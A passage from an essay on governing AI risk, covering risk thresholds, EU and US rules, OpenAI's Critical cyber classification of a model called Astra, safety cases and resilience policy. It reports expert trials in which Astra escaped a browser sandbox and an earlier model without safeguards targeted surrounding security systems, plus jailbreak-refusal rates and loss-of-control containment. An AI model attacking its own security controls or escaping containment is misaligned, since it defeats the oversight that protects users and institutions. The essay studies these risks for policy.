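People have to choose the limits, because a risk model can't determine them. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million under a British rule for transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion under a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels. The total risk allowed also depends on how many dangers have their own limit. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. An AI company that set a safe-looking limit for each of 50 dangers could end up accepting a large risk overall.

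Another problem is that a company might count only the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already make possible. If every company did this, each could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also think that until people can estimate the risks more reliably, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

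### What the current rules require

Existing rules for AI rely mostly on thresholds for computing power and capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's 2025 code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk in terms of what models can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They estimate the probability and severity of each, but may do so in words.

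A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they will judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. New York has passed a similar law. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched particular model abilities with particular safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

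None of these rules requires anyone to state an overall probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and neither does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's decisions about its model GPT-6 Astra show how a company can act without one. Under the framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
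- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that it had. Astra had scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

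The classification required OpenAI to guard against criminal use of Astra and against Astra acting without permission. In OpenAI's own testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests from people trying to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did.

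OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened these protections, and kept some of its largest training runs for later models on hold until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the protections might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

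People with p(doom)s of zero and 50% could both accept that Astra can break into a browser, and both want to keep that ability away from criminals. But OpenAI still had to judge likelihoods. In August it said it could not rule out Critical ability. Almost nothing can be ruled out with certainty, so it must have thought the chance was high enough to matter. It later judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without saying how small a risk is sufficient.

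If criminals made 1,000 attempts to trick Astra, and it refused 91.5% of them and OpenAI's other filters caught 95% of the rest, about four would succeed. Four successes might be tolerable if each attacker defaced a website, but not if each shut down a hospital. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to worry, but it then needs some estimate of risk to judge whether it has done enough.

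### Making the case for safety

Regulators can expose those judgements by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for Astra might claim that criminals could not use it to attack a power grid. Smaller claims would support that one, for example that Astra refuses most such requests, that filters catch most of the others, and that OpenAI would notice the rest in time. A regulator could then challenge the weakest claim without disputing anyone's p(doom).

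Safety cases can also give people false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger. A company eager to release a model could make the same mistake. MIRI's worry about a system that behaves well only in tests would apply to almost every claim in a safety case for superintelligence.

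### Preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask governments to prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Such policies include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a stronger free press. People who expect AI to develop slowly and people who fear extinction could support all of these.

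Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of computer security favours this approach. Programs called fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it unusual inputs, have long outperformed people, and anyone can download them. Governments didn't ban them, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, so they want governments to help these institutions find their weaknesses before attackers do. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop terrorists who had never used AI.

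Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. Such a policy depends on a single barrier, and could collapse if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one. They think downloadable models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. But a few months could matter a lot to a hospital that needs to update its software, and they accept that limiting access may help in the short run.

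Resilience is also difficult for governments to implement, and even a policy that would help in every possible future only helps if it is carried out. Legislators have to fund resilience, and agencies have to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concede that the American federal government isn't known for doing this well. They suspect that this is why restrictions on a few companies look so tempting.

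Some forms of resilience could matter even after a superintelligence had escaped human control, although better hospital software would do little against it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes keeping it physically possible to contain an AI from making sure that people could survive the containment. If shutting down data centres would also stop food deliveries and hospital equipment, a government might hesitate until it was too late. Backup systems that run without AI would make it easier to act, and would also help after an ordinary power cut or cyberattack.

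Even measures that everyone supports compete for money. A minister who can afford either backup systems for hospitals or inspections of AI laboratories has to decide which danger to spend the money on. If she considers only Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, she still has to make that choice and judge roughly how likely each danger is.

It is harder to avoid judging how likely each future is when a policy helps in one and does harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor say that releasing models for anyone to download would spread power and strengthen defences if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage such releases for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. But governments cannot take back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so this advice makes sense only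 if they think a dangerous superintelligence is unlikely to come from a model already released.
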